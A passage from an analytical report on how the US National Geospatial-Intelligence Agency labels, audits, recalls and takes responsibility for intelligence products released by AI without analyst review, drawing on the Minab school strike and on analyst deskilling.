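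| Software | Software | Nobody examined this item, so it is only as good as the model. |

Products are easiest to misread when software does the analysis and a person sends the result. A duty officer who forwards forty alerts at three in the morning has helped disseminate them, and a commander could mistake that for approval of their contents.

The matrix, as Whitworth described it, also leaves out two important steps, confirming the detections and writing the text. An analyst may have checked every aircraft the software found, or may have counted the aircraft while a language model wrote an explanation that nobody read. NGA's matrix may cover such cases, since Breaking Defense describes it as showing the type and level of AI involvement. If it doesn't, the sentence "No analyst has checked this report against the image" would help readers more than extra rows would.

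Whitworth's phrase about human hands applies only to products in the table's last row. If the agency puts the same border around a count that an analyst made and software only delivered, some readers will distrust good work because of how it reached them.

When software adds the label, nobody can forget to add it, but the label is only as accurate as the data behind it. The software might record that a person was involved even if an analyst only opened and closed the report. The label should therefore describe a report as checked only when an analyst has recorded a decision about the image, and as unchecked otherwise.

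### What a reader still needs to know

Whitworth wanted commanders to understand "the risk continuum that we're all operating under". To understand it, they need to know how likely a report is to be wrong, and a description of how NGA made the report does not include that probability.

The most useful number on a label is the share of recent, similar reports that turned out to be right, calculated separately for each type of object and region. In the launcher example, 65 per cent of the model's unreviewed reports were right where launchers were more common, but only 15 per cent where they were rarer. A single accuracy figure from the model's accreditation would mislead readers about at least one of those regions. For a count, the typical size of the error is more useful, for example "usually within one aircraft".

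Readers also need the date of the image, because software can produce a report today from an image taken last month. They also need to know how much of the site was visible.

Agreement from another source can change the picture completely. Suppose a radar check responds to 80 per cent of real launchers and to 10 per cent of the sheds that the model mistakes for them. Before the check, there are 180 true reports for every 98 false ones. Then

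odds if radar agrees = (180 / 98) × (0.8 / 0.1) = 14.7, or 94 per cent right

odds if radar disagrees = (180 / 98) × (0.2 / 0.9) = 0.41, or 29 per cent right

A commander might reasonably act on the first kind of report and order another image for the second kind. This works only if the sources are independent, because another report based on the same image adds no new evidence.

All this fits in a short label. For the invented airfield, it could read: "Image of 3 May, 09:40. Nine-tenths of the parking area visible. Similar counts are usually within one aircraft. No other source. No analyst check." NGA has good reason to keep such figures from adversaries, but it already trusts the readers of these products with intelligence.

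### Whether labels change what readers do

A warning that is identical on every product cannot help a reader tell right reports from wrong ones. Suppose that 65 of 100 reports are right, and that a general warning makes a commander cautious enough to act on 60 of the 100 instead of 80. Because the warning doesn't show which reports to drop, the commander will on average act on 39 right reports and 21 wrong ones, instead of 52 and 28. The share of wrong reports among those acted on is still 35 percent.

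Now suppose the label separates the reports into 50 that are 90 per cent likely to be right and 50 that are 40 per cent likely. A commander who acts only on the better half will act on 45 right reports and 5 wrong ones.

Reassuring descriptions have the same weakness. In the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets deferred more to an adviser described as well tested, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the cadets could not use the description to tell which advice to follow. Labelling reports "from an accredited model" might likewise raise a commander's trust in both wrong and right reports. The experiment did not test whether a confidence figure for each answer would work better.

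Confidence figures can help only if they are calibrated, and even then a reader under pressure may ignore them. Neither Whitworth nor the NGA spokesperson mentioned any test of how readers respond to the label. NGA could run one cheaply by giving officers old reports whose accuracy it has since established. The reports would carry no label, the plain border, or the border and an error rate, and NGA would record how often officers act on the accurate reports and how often on the inaccurate ones. A good label widens the gap between those two rates, while one that lowers both together has only made officers more cautious.

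### Copies without the border

A border can mark a finished document, but much of what NGA sends out is data. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its Maven Smart System in 2024. In one example that Palantir published in March 2026, Palantir's software took in detections from an outside AI system, and AI agents could then answer questions about them in ordinary language. In another, an agent used detections from drones to recommend next steps.

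The label could easily get lost when a detection is copied, and neither CSIS's account of the software nor Breaking Defense's account of the label indicates whether the two stay together. Software that imports the object, place, time and score of each detection will omit the border unless NGA also supplies its contents as data. An officer might then copy "twelve fighters at Airfield A" from the map onto a briefing slide. If someone else then entered the aircraft's positions in a target file, the record that planners keep on a possible target, nobody reading the file could tell that no analyst had looked at the image.

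If a label is lost, one detection can also look like two reports when it reaches a commander on the map and again in an agent's summary. In the radar example, a commander who treated the copy as independent confirmation would raise the estimate from 65 to 94 per cent without any new evidence.

Each detection should have an identifying number and a field that shows whether an analyst has checked it, and every copy should keep both. A summary based on several detections should be marked unchecked if any of them is. When a user validates a detection in the Maven Smart System, the software should record who did so and which image they saw. Otherwise a quick click on "accept" would mark an unchecked detection as checked in every copy at once.

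### The school in Minab

A strike on an Iranian girls' school shows how long a wrong record can last and how little a warning may do to stop people using it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon's early assessments indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. President Trump disputed this, saying "I don't think it was us" (AP, 2026), but later allowed that a mistake or old intelligence was possible.

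The building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated it from the compound by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. A similar analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

One analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database, which still lacked the correction about seven years later. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual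 entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the school was on "lists of verified targets". If the military also used the word "verified", the label remained in use after the facts behind it had changed.

Officers had further chances to catch the error. When targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify it with NGA's imagery or data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* infers that targeting moved too fast for this check. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders also bypassed database alerts that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and two of the sources gave "expediency"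 as the reason. The alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

If those sources are right, this is strong evidence against relying on a label alone. The alerts were more specific than "machine-generated GEOINT" because they told commanders what was wrong with the data and what to do about it, but commanders in a hurry still went ahead.

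Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline mentions only AI, but the article treats it as one of several causes.

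According to this later account, Maven helped staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel also expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the records on Minab. Meanwhile, the command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

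The March and September accounts can both be true. People failed to correct an old record, and others assumed that software would notice.

The Pentagon's findings could settle more of this, but it had not published them by mid-October. Bloomberg reported then that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). No release appears to have followed, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

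No public evidence found so far ties the strike to an unreviewed NGA product. The known error began in a DIA record, and re-examining NGA's imagery might have exposed it. But an unreviewed report that misidentifies a building could enter a database the same way and stay there just as long.

### Audits and a limit that stops release

Readers will report only some of the errors that NGA needs to correct. The agency therefore needs analysts to audit a random sample of its products after release. The analysts should study each image before they see the report, so that the model's answer does not influence theirs.

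If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no error in n reports is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest error rate still compatible with a clean audit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3 / n

If an audit of 300 reports finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, as it was for detections in a model test. One error would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and two to about 2.1 per cent. At ten minutes per report, the audit takes 50 hours of analysts' time.

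That assurance covers only the mix of reports in the sample. If the 300 are spread evenly over ten kinds of product, each kind has only 30, and the error rate for any one kind could be almost 10 per cent even if the audit finds no errors. Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only four in five, a clean audit of 300 reports supports an upper limit of about 1.25 per cent on the error rate.

Auditing reports does not reveal missed objects, so analysts must also check images that produced no report. Random sampling works badly because misses are rare. In the launcher example, the model missed 20 launchers, a tenth of the total, among the 9,722 sites it did not flag. A random audit of 300 of those sites has a 54 per cent chance of finding none of the launchers.

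Analysts would do better to concentrate on sites where a miss is likely, such as those that scored just below the release threshold. If 500 such sites contain 15 of the missing launchers, examining 300 of them would find about nine. The agency should still examine some randomly chosen sites, because a well-camouflaged launcher may get a very low score.

NGA should also decide before release how many audit errors will stop a product from going out automatically. Suppose it considers an error rate of 1 per cent acceptable and 4 per cent unacceptable, audits 300 reports a week, and stops release if it finds seven or more errors. This rule would stop release needlessly in about 3 per cent of weeks if the true rate were 1 per cent, and would stop it in about 96 per cent of weeks if the true rate were 4 per cent. A lower limit would detect a high error rate sooner but cause more needless stops,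 and after several of those, managers will be tempted to overrule the next stop.

Some errors, such as identifying a school as a military building, should stop release even if they happen only once. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Hudson is writing about strikes, but the rule for intelligence products should also be set in advance, because the people who would have to order a pause after a serious mistake are often under the most pressure to carry on.

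A weekly audit is too slow for products that readers may act on within hours. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. An audit can improve later reports, but it would find an error in one of these products too late to protect anyone from it.

### Recalling a wrong report

When an audit finds an error in a report, NGA has to tell everyone who received it. That could be many people, since the Maven Smart System alone has more than 100,000 users, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Not all of them see NGA's detections, and far fewer would have opened any one report, but NGA can identify those readers only if the software logs who opens each report.

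A recall should change the data as well as inform readers. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab was a correction, but it failed because it never changed the record that targeters used. If each detection had an identifying number, software could find every copy and mark it as withdrawn on the map, in the target file and in any summary based on it. Someone would still have to contact the people who used briefing slides or printed pages containing the detection. Allies need the notice too, because the Maven Smart System can send products to partner networks automatically.

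One wrong report often means there are others. If the model mistook a certain style of shed for a launcher, NGA should look for every report from the same version of the model that shows a similar building. It could suspend them all at once and restore the correct ones after an analyst has checked them. The suspension notice should state what was wrong, when the fault began and what readers should use instead.

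Recipients also need to learn the cause quickly, and the aftermath of Minab is a poor model for that. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, including material that could have helped commanders avoid mistakes in the strikes they were still ordering. The sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official disputed that criticism, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the review and the two could not run at the same time. Even so, a notice that a record is wrong can go out the same day, without waiting for an inquiry into fault that can take many months.

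### Keeping errors out of the next model

If NGA files unreviewed products in the same archive as analysts' work, the next model will train on the last one's errors and can repeat them, including errors that were withdrawn or never discovered.

If engineers used all 278 flags in the launcher example as new training examples, 35 per cent of the pictures labelled "launcher" would show something else. The 20 launchers that the model missed would be labelled as empty ground. After retraining, the model would probably give the sheds higher scores, so the false reports would pass a stricter threshold and carry a higher confidence figure.

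Tests might not reveal the problem if the engineers draw their test images from the same archive. The sheds will be labelled as launchers there too, so the model will score higher as it repeats the error more consistently. Language models have an equivalent weakness. If an earlier model invented the phrase "in preparation for an exercise" and a few hundred reports now contain it, a later model will learn it as NGA's normal way of explaining a busy airfield.

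The field that marks a detection as unchecked can prevent most of this. Training software should exclude these detections until an analyst has examined the image, and drop every item NGA has recalled. Audited products are the best replacement because analysts have examined those images without seeing the model's answer. However, an audit of 300 reports a week yields only about 15,600 checked examples a year, mostly of common objects, so NGA would still have to pay people to label rare ones.

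## Deciding who answers for a report no analyst approved

After NGA withdraws a wrong report, someone has to explain to the people who relied on it how the mistake happened. For an ordinary report, the analyst who approved it does this. When software released the report, someone else has to, and NGA does not appear to have said publicly who.

### What an analyst's approval provides

In the hypothetical airfield example, if a commander doubts the count of twelve fighters, the analyst can explain that she left out an old wreck beside the runway. She can defend the number to a general who expected more, or change it when a better image arrives. If she was wrong, she can find out what misled her, and her supervisor can recheck other reports where she may have made the same mistake.

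Software can do part of this by showing the boxes it drew and their scores, and engineers can retrain the model after an error. But a score doesn't show why the model counted an object. If the model counted the wreck as a thirteenth fighter, nobody at NGA made that judgement, so nobody can explain it.

According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth wanted readers of machine-generated products to be able to "possibly ask additional questions". They can do that only if someone at NGA is on duty to take the question and can open the image. In effect, an analyst would start reviewing the report after its release, when a commander asked about it.

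### The people who could answer instead

At least five people or organisations could answer for the report in the analyst's place. What each can fairly be held responsible for depends on what they could have known before the report went out and what they had the power to stop.

| | Could have known | Could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditor of the model | Its error rates, and which objects and places the test left out | Approval for uses the model handles badly |
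| Official who authorised the product line | Roughly how many reports would be wrong, and who would receive them | Release without review, or further releases after errors came to light |
| Agency director | That NGA releases such products, and under what policy | The whole practice, but rarely a single report |
| Contractor | Weak spots in the training data, and changes between versions | Faults in the model, but not NGA's decision to rely on it |
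| Commander who acts | What is at stake, and what other sources show | The action, but not the wrong report |

The official who authorised the product line comes closest to replacing the analyst as the person who answers for a report. That official accepted the release threshold, could estimate the number of errors and could have kept a person in the process. An accreditor who approved a model to assist analysts has no control over a later decision to use it without them. The director is formally responsible for everything NGA sends out, and Congress can question her about the policy, but she cannot be expected to explain an individual count at an airfield.

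Contractors may be the hardest to question. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 review in which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, examined how its vendors followed its guidelines on responsible AI. Contractors tended to omit even basic details of how their algorithms worked from their worksheets. The review also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check compliance and depended on vendors to monitor themselves. This matters more to NGA now that it accredits companies' models, because if it doesn't know how a model changed, it cannot tell whether the contractor is at fault.

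### What the rules require

Two directives set the basic rules for analysis across the intelligence agencies. Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose main text dates from 2015, requires analytic products to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from judgement and consider alternatives. Agencies must also evaluate their own products against these standards. Directive 206, from the same year, requires products to cite their sources so that readers can trace them.

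A machine-generated count can meet much of what these standards require. Its label can give an error rate, and its citation can be the image's identifying number. But both directives apply to analytic products, and an agency could treat a bare count as data, in which case the standards might not apply at all. They are harder to avoid if a language model adds an explanation to the count.

The intelligence community's 2020 AI ethics framework deals more directly with responsibility. It advises agencies to decide before deployment who will maintain, monitor and update a system, and to keep track of its versions. It is only guidance, and an agency could follow it without making anyone answerable for a particular report.

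The most specific rule was in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden White House issued in October 2024 under a memorandum known as NSM-25. It barred agencies from producing and disseminating reports based solely on AI output "without sufficient warnings that enable the reader" to recognise them as such, so unreviewed reports were allowed if they carried an adequate warning. NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" border, which Whitworth described in June 2025, looks like a way to comply, although he did not mention the framework in the remarks that Breaking Defense quoted.

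The framework also presumed that AI was "high-impact" if it was an agency's sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis. The agency then had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and establish "clear human accountability". Where practicable, people outside the development team also had to evaluate the system. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for a year at a time, but could not waive the rule on warnings.

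An agency could avoid the presumption more easily than the rule on warnings. If a duty officer forwarded the software's report, AI was no longer the sole means of disseminating it, and the agency could also argue that a bare count was not finished analysis. The framework's general definition of high-impact AI might still have covered the report if it was a principal basis for a dangerous decision. The report still needed a warning, because the rule on warnings covered any report whose content came only from AI.

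The framework is most likely no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, which the memorandum does not name, because the framework was written to fulfil a requirement of NSM-25. Critics read it that way. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy group EPIC, lists the framework's prohibited uses among the protections that accompanied the old memorandum. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls NSM-25 outdated and a burden on AI adoption.

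*SI Ethics*, the intelligence community's public page on the subject, still listed the framework in November 2026, which is some evidence that it remains in force. The framework's title had been updated to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current term for AI. Agencies may be using the framework as a stopgap, but more likely someone updated the terms on the page and left the old document in place. Listing guidance on a web page does not put it back into force after the president has rescinded it.

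NSPM-11 contains no similar rule on warnings, but it ordered a new AI governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, and either could contain one. The memorandum holds commanders, directors and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for certain obligations, but these concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties and privacy. They don't clearly cover a wrong count of foreign missile launchers. The memorandum also requires agencies to test AI systems rigorously and to be able to monitor and correct them. Unless a newer rule requires the label, NGA can now decide whether to keep it.

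### Why the weapons directive does not settle the matter

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy in war, does not govern intelligence reports. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the version of the directive that was in force when NSPM-11 ordered an update. It sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Toh and Ayoub explain that it requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected.

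Software that reports a launcher does not fire at it. If an operator selects the launcher as a target because of that report, the weapon is still semi-autonomous under the directive, even if the operator does not know that nobody checked the image.

Some analysts want to move this boundary. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, the weapons rules might cover an NGA detection that goes directly into strike software, but they still would not cover a report to a policymaker. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, favors tighter definitions over a complete rewrite.

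A broader directive might not settle who answers for an error. Toh and Ayoub point out that the 2023 version does not specify who is accountable when an autonomous weapon causes damage that violates the laws of war.

### Records for "after the bad drop"

Whitworth had raised the problem before he led NGA, when he pressed Maven's chief on record-keeping and on what would happen "after the bad drop", meaning after a bomb hits the wrong target. It was a good objection, because an investigator usually cannot tell from a wrong report alone who was at fault.

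Whenever it released a report, the software would have to save the model version, the input image, the score, the release threshold and the recipients. The version shows whether the model that ran was the one that passed the test. The image lets an analyst see whether the mistake was easy to make. A score of 0.91 against a threshold of 0.90 means the report barely qualified. If the threshold had been 0.95 a week earlier, an investigator would want to know who lowered it. The list of recipients shows who may have acted on the report.

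NGA should also keep old versions of its models so that engineers can run the same image through the same version again. If the score differs, something else has changed, such as how the software compresses images.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. At one kilobyte each, records of five million detections a day would take less than two terabytes a year, a tiny fraction of NGA's cloud storage. The images take far more space, but each needs to be stored only once, no matter how many detections it contains.

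Keeping the records complete may be harder. According to the NGA Office of Inspector General, Maven's managers were told in an October 2024 security evaluation to fill in mandatory details about the programme's assets in the database NGA uses to track its systems. A year later, inspectors found unauthorised software on NGA's networks (NGA Office of Inspector General, 2025). Neither finding concerns records of detections, but both suggest NGA has had trouble keeping track of what it runs. NSPM-11 should help with the version record, since it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

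### A gap in responsibility, or a decision that someone made

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in which the makers and operators of a machine that learns its own behaviour may have too little control over it to be blamed fairly. Toh and Ayoub see a practical version of this in the Pentagon. They write that its framework for investigating civilian harm does not address AI's role in decisions, and that it has no independent process for investigating how AI-generated intelligence contributes to lethal errors. They want guidance on how to divide responsibility among operators, commanders and developers.

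Another worry is that the commander will end up with all the responsibility. Whitworth said in 2024 that accountability remained with a commander, which is the military's ordinary rule. With unreviewed reports, though, the commander may have to answer for a model's mistake about an image without having seen the image or chosen the model. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

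The opposing argument is that an official who authorises a tested process is accountable for that decision. An official who approves a vaccine answers for its known side effects without having examined every patient. Similarly, an NGA official who approves a product's release after seeing its error rates has made a decision that an investigator can examine.

This can be more honest than a review in name only. The army targeter in Manson's account who kept clicking "accept" gave each target a human approval. If one of those targets had been wrong, the record would have shown him as responsible, rather than whoever gave him more targets than he could check.

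Both views can be tested on one wrong report. In the launcher example, NGA releases reports above the stricter threshold without review, and about 10 in every 160 are false. Suppose one of the false reports places a launcher at a farm. The object is a grain auger, a long tube on a wheeled frame, and a strike on it kills the farmer's family.

The records may show that somebody made an ordinary mistake. If NGA had approved the product only for monitoring and the report clearly stated that limit, the commander answers for striking without a further check. If the limit disappeared when software copied the detection onto a map, the map's operators have to explain why. If engineers installed a new version of the model without retesting it, they answer for that. If readers had already reported two other augers, the official in charge of the product has to explain why it kept going out. Someone is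 answerable in each of these cases, but without good records it would look as if no one were.

Responsibility is harder to assign when everybody followed the rules. Suppose that NGA had approved the product for targeting, its tests were sound, and a radar image seemed to confirm the launcher. Critics are right that nobody at NGA could then explain the judgement about the farm, because nobody made one. But the authorising official had accepted about ten false reports in every 160 for use in strikes, and needs to defend that choice.

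The official would also have to explain why no analyst checked the report. The careful analyst in the launcher example would have had a four-in-five chance of stopping this report, while the less careful one would have had a one-in-twenty chance and would probably have taken the blame. The argument for authorising a process is therefore strong when the alternative is nominal review, but much weaker when the alternative is a careful check.

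Authorisation makes an official accountable only if the approval states the expected error rate and the permitted uses, the official has the power to stop release, and someone outside the programme can investigate. NGA may have such arrangements in its classified policies. Its public statements describe a label and an accreditation process but no official who answers for a product line, so outsiders cannot tell whether NGA has closed the accountability gap that critics describe.

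### What inspectors and Congress have examined

NGA's inspector general is well placed to find out because the office has access to classified work and is independent of the managers who run the programmes. It has examined NGA's AI at least twice, but neither public summary mentions reports released without review.

The first examination was a December 2024 audit that Congress had required in the 2023 Intelligence Authorization Act. The NGA Office of Inspector General found that NGA was following the intelligence community's policies on the ethical use of AI but had no complete inventory of its AI for collection and analysis. The incomplete data made it harder for NGA to answer requests from Congress and to judge whether its AI projects were effective. On 24 March 2025, ten weeks before Whitworth described the label, the inspectors closed the recommendation to build an inventory. Such an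 inventory does not necessarily show which AI capabilities send out reports that nobody has checked.

The second was the joint evaluation of Maven, which the Pentagon's inspector general started on its own initiative in September 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*. The evaluation took 17 months. Its stated aim was to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its operations and supplied it to the military. That could include the accuracy of unreviewed reports, but the public summary does not mention accuracy.

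The inspectors did recommend a formal, documented process for fielding Maven's AI, with milestones and a way to submit and prioritise requests. A public listing for the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (Department of War OIG, 2026) shows one recommendation, which is still open. The Department of War OIG (2026), as the Pentagon's inspector general is now called, says there is no redacted version of the full evaluation.

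Two later reviews may be more relevant. In March 2026 the NGA Office of Inspector General began work on two management alerts about NGA's support to targeting and to combatant commands, both due in May. Their objectives are classified. The Iran war had just begun, so the alerts may concern the war's first strikes, but the timing is the only public evidence for that.

Congress has paid more attention to weapons than to the intelligence reports that inform their use. In 2025 it began requiring the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about waivers of Directive 3000.09, according to Toh and Ayoub. In a letter about the directive's update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect civilians in allied countries from autonomous weapons, and how the Pentagon would prevent adversaries from manipulating these systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. The question about manipulation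 applies equally to intelligence software, which an inflatable decoy launcher can fool before any weapon is involved.

Toh and Ayoub doubt that Congress can do much with the information it has. They write that Congress often lacks the expertise and resources to examine intelligence work and has few incentives to challenge the executive branch on such matters. Even the 2024 framework, while it applied, required agencies to list their high-impact AI but not to send the list to Congress.

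Lawmakers have, however, already ordered a kind of inspection that would also work for NGA's label. Under the 2020 defence authorisation act, NGA's inspectors repeatedly checked the classification markings on the agency's reports. For the last round, in September 2025, they examined a representative sample of finished reports and found the markings accurate, with minor exceptions. They could sample machine-generated products the same way, compare each label with the record of what people and software had done, and ask NGA which official had authorised the release.

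## What imagery analysts do when they no longer check each item

Analysts need to be able to read an image without a model's help to audit machine-generated reports, correct the model and answer a commander's questions. NGA's current analysts learned to do this by spending years looking at images. If software takes over the routine part of that work, the agency has to decide what analysts will do with the time they save and how new analysts will learn to read images.

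### The work NGA describes

In June 2025, Whitworth called experienced analysts "coaches and mentors" to the models but gave few details of the job. In practice, it would mean finding what a model gets wrong and supplying better examples. An analyst who notices that the model keeps counting a wreck as a fighter could collect forty images of wrecks, label them, and check whether the next version still makes the mistake.

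NGA also expects analysts to spend more time on interpretation. In May 2026, ISS Tracker reported that analysts increasingly rely on AI agents to identify objects and pick out unusual activity, which leaves the analysts to work out what it means. Markham's aim to get information to analysts in minutes instead of hours serves the same purpose. At the invented airfield, software would report that the number of fighters had risen from four to twelve, and an analyst would spend the morning working out whether an exercise explains the increase.

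People will probably also keep making the difficult identifications. Whitworth said at the Council on Foreign Relations that NGA makes more positive identifications than almost any other US agency, and that telling combatants from noncombatants is difficult.

NGA has not published a list of tasks reserved for people. In April 2026 Jay Harless, its director of human development, said the agency was separating what to automate, what to augment and what to keep "purely human", according to CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’*. His deputy, Sasha Muth, expected the overhaul to take three to five years, with much of 2026 spent on "structural things" such as when and how analysts use AI. NGA was therefore still settling these questions ten months after Whitworth described the label for unreviewed products.

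### Tasks removed and jobs removed

In the talk that Breaking Defense covered, Whitworth said, "We're not fearful about whether it replaces people's jobs." But Muth told the audience in April that there was "a lot of fear" among agency employees that their jobs would disappear.

Software can take over a task without removing anyone's job. According to Markham, automated tools do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work. If basic work fills half of an analyst's 40-hour week, the tools would free six hours per analyst. For a team of 20, that is 120 hours a week, or three full-time posts. Managers could cut three posts, publish more reports, or use the time for auditing and harder analysis.

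Demand for more reports could easily absorb the time analysts save. In May 2025 Whitworth said that key publication rates for products with Cabinet-level readers had risen nearly eightfold in his three years as director. He linked the rise to world events, not to automation. An agency under that much demand will find it hard to set aside hours for training.

NGA lost staff in 2025, though public accounts attribute this to government-wide cuts, not AI. In March that year, Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data* (2025) described the agency as growing rapidly, including in developing its workforce. By June 2026, Novelly described it as rebuilding after cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Nobody has said publicly how many people left. NGA's published total of about 14,500 staff does not count imagery analysts separately, so it cannot show how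 many of them left.

NGA is hiring again, and Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate operations director, said in June 2026 that every new employee must show some ability in AI and data management, and that all existing staff must take training in both. The agency also has a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), which it describes as a certification for everyone who codes or uses GEOINT AI. These programmes teach people to work with models. NGA presumably still teaches image-reading elsewhere, but its recent public statements about training barely mention it, even though people need to have seen decoys to teach a model to recognise them.

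NGA has handed much of the labelling to a contractor. When NGA (2024) invited bids for the contract, called Sequoia, it set a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years and described the work as its largest labelling effort to date. In September 2025 it chose Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that the contract runs for three years, with an option for four more. If NGA spent the full amount evenly over seven years, it would pay about $101 million a year, though it may spend less. According to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*, the company's partners include BAE Systems and Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence.

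The contract should relieve analysts of what Whitworth once called an "additional tax" on their time, but it will not replace their judgement. By October 2026 Enabled Intelligence had 150 employees in Virginia, and its annotators took geospatial training and were about 95 per cent accurate, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026). That may be accurate enough for training a model, but it would be a serious problem in a test set. A flawless model would appear to be wrong about one time in twenty, so testers could not use those labels to show an error rate of 1 per cent. Experienced analysts would have to decide the labels on test images, especially for rare or disguised equipment.

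### How routine checking trains analysts

A new analyst who checks ordinary airfield counts sees the same runway in snow, haze and low sun. After a few months she knows which shed looks like a launcher and that the wreck never moves. A senior colleague corrects her when she miscounts. Some years later she can look at an unfamiliar base and sense that something is wrong. The agency can then ask her to audit or correct a model.

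Studies of people who read overhead images support the idea that this expertise is real and takes time to acquire. *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility* (Matzen, Haass and colleagues) recorded eye movements during a search for targets in radar images and found striking differences between professional analysts and novices. *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes* (Skog et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the most conspicuous features of aerial photographs consistently drew the eyes of novices but not those of expert surveyors at Britain's national mapping agency. This difference is relevant to imagery analysts because a camouflaged launcher is rarely the most conspicuous object in an image.

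If software releases the routine counts, new analysts lose the first stage of this training, but the shortage of experts appears only years later. Suppose a unit has 40 analysts who can audit a model, loses four a year, and needs five years to train a replacement. If it stops training, it will still have 36 after one year but only 20 after five. If managers restart training then, the first new auditors will qualify five years later, as the last of the original 40 leave.

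NGA's own personnel managers have seen the danger. Muth told the forum that one of her biggest fears was that "we're going to lose a lot of our expertise" during the transition, by automating work without modernising job requirements enough. Novelly paraphrases what is probably the same remark as a different fear, that employees will depend on AI so heavily that their skills waste away. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the wasting of a skill that someone already had, and notes that it shows up when people do worse on assessments they used to pass. A junior analyst who never learned the skill has no earlier score for comparison, so managers could easily miss the gap.

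### What happened to endoscopists

The closest measured evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Doctors steer a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Like imagery analysts, they search a cluttered picture for something small.

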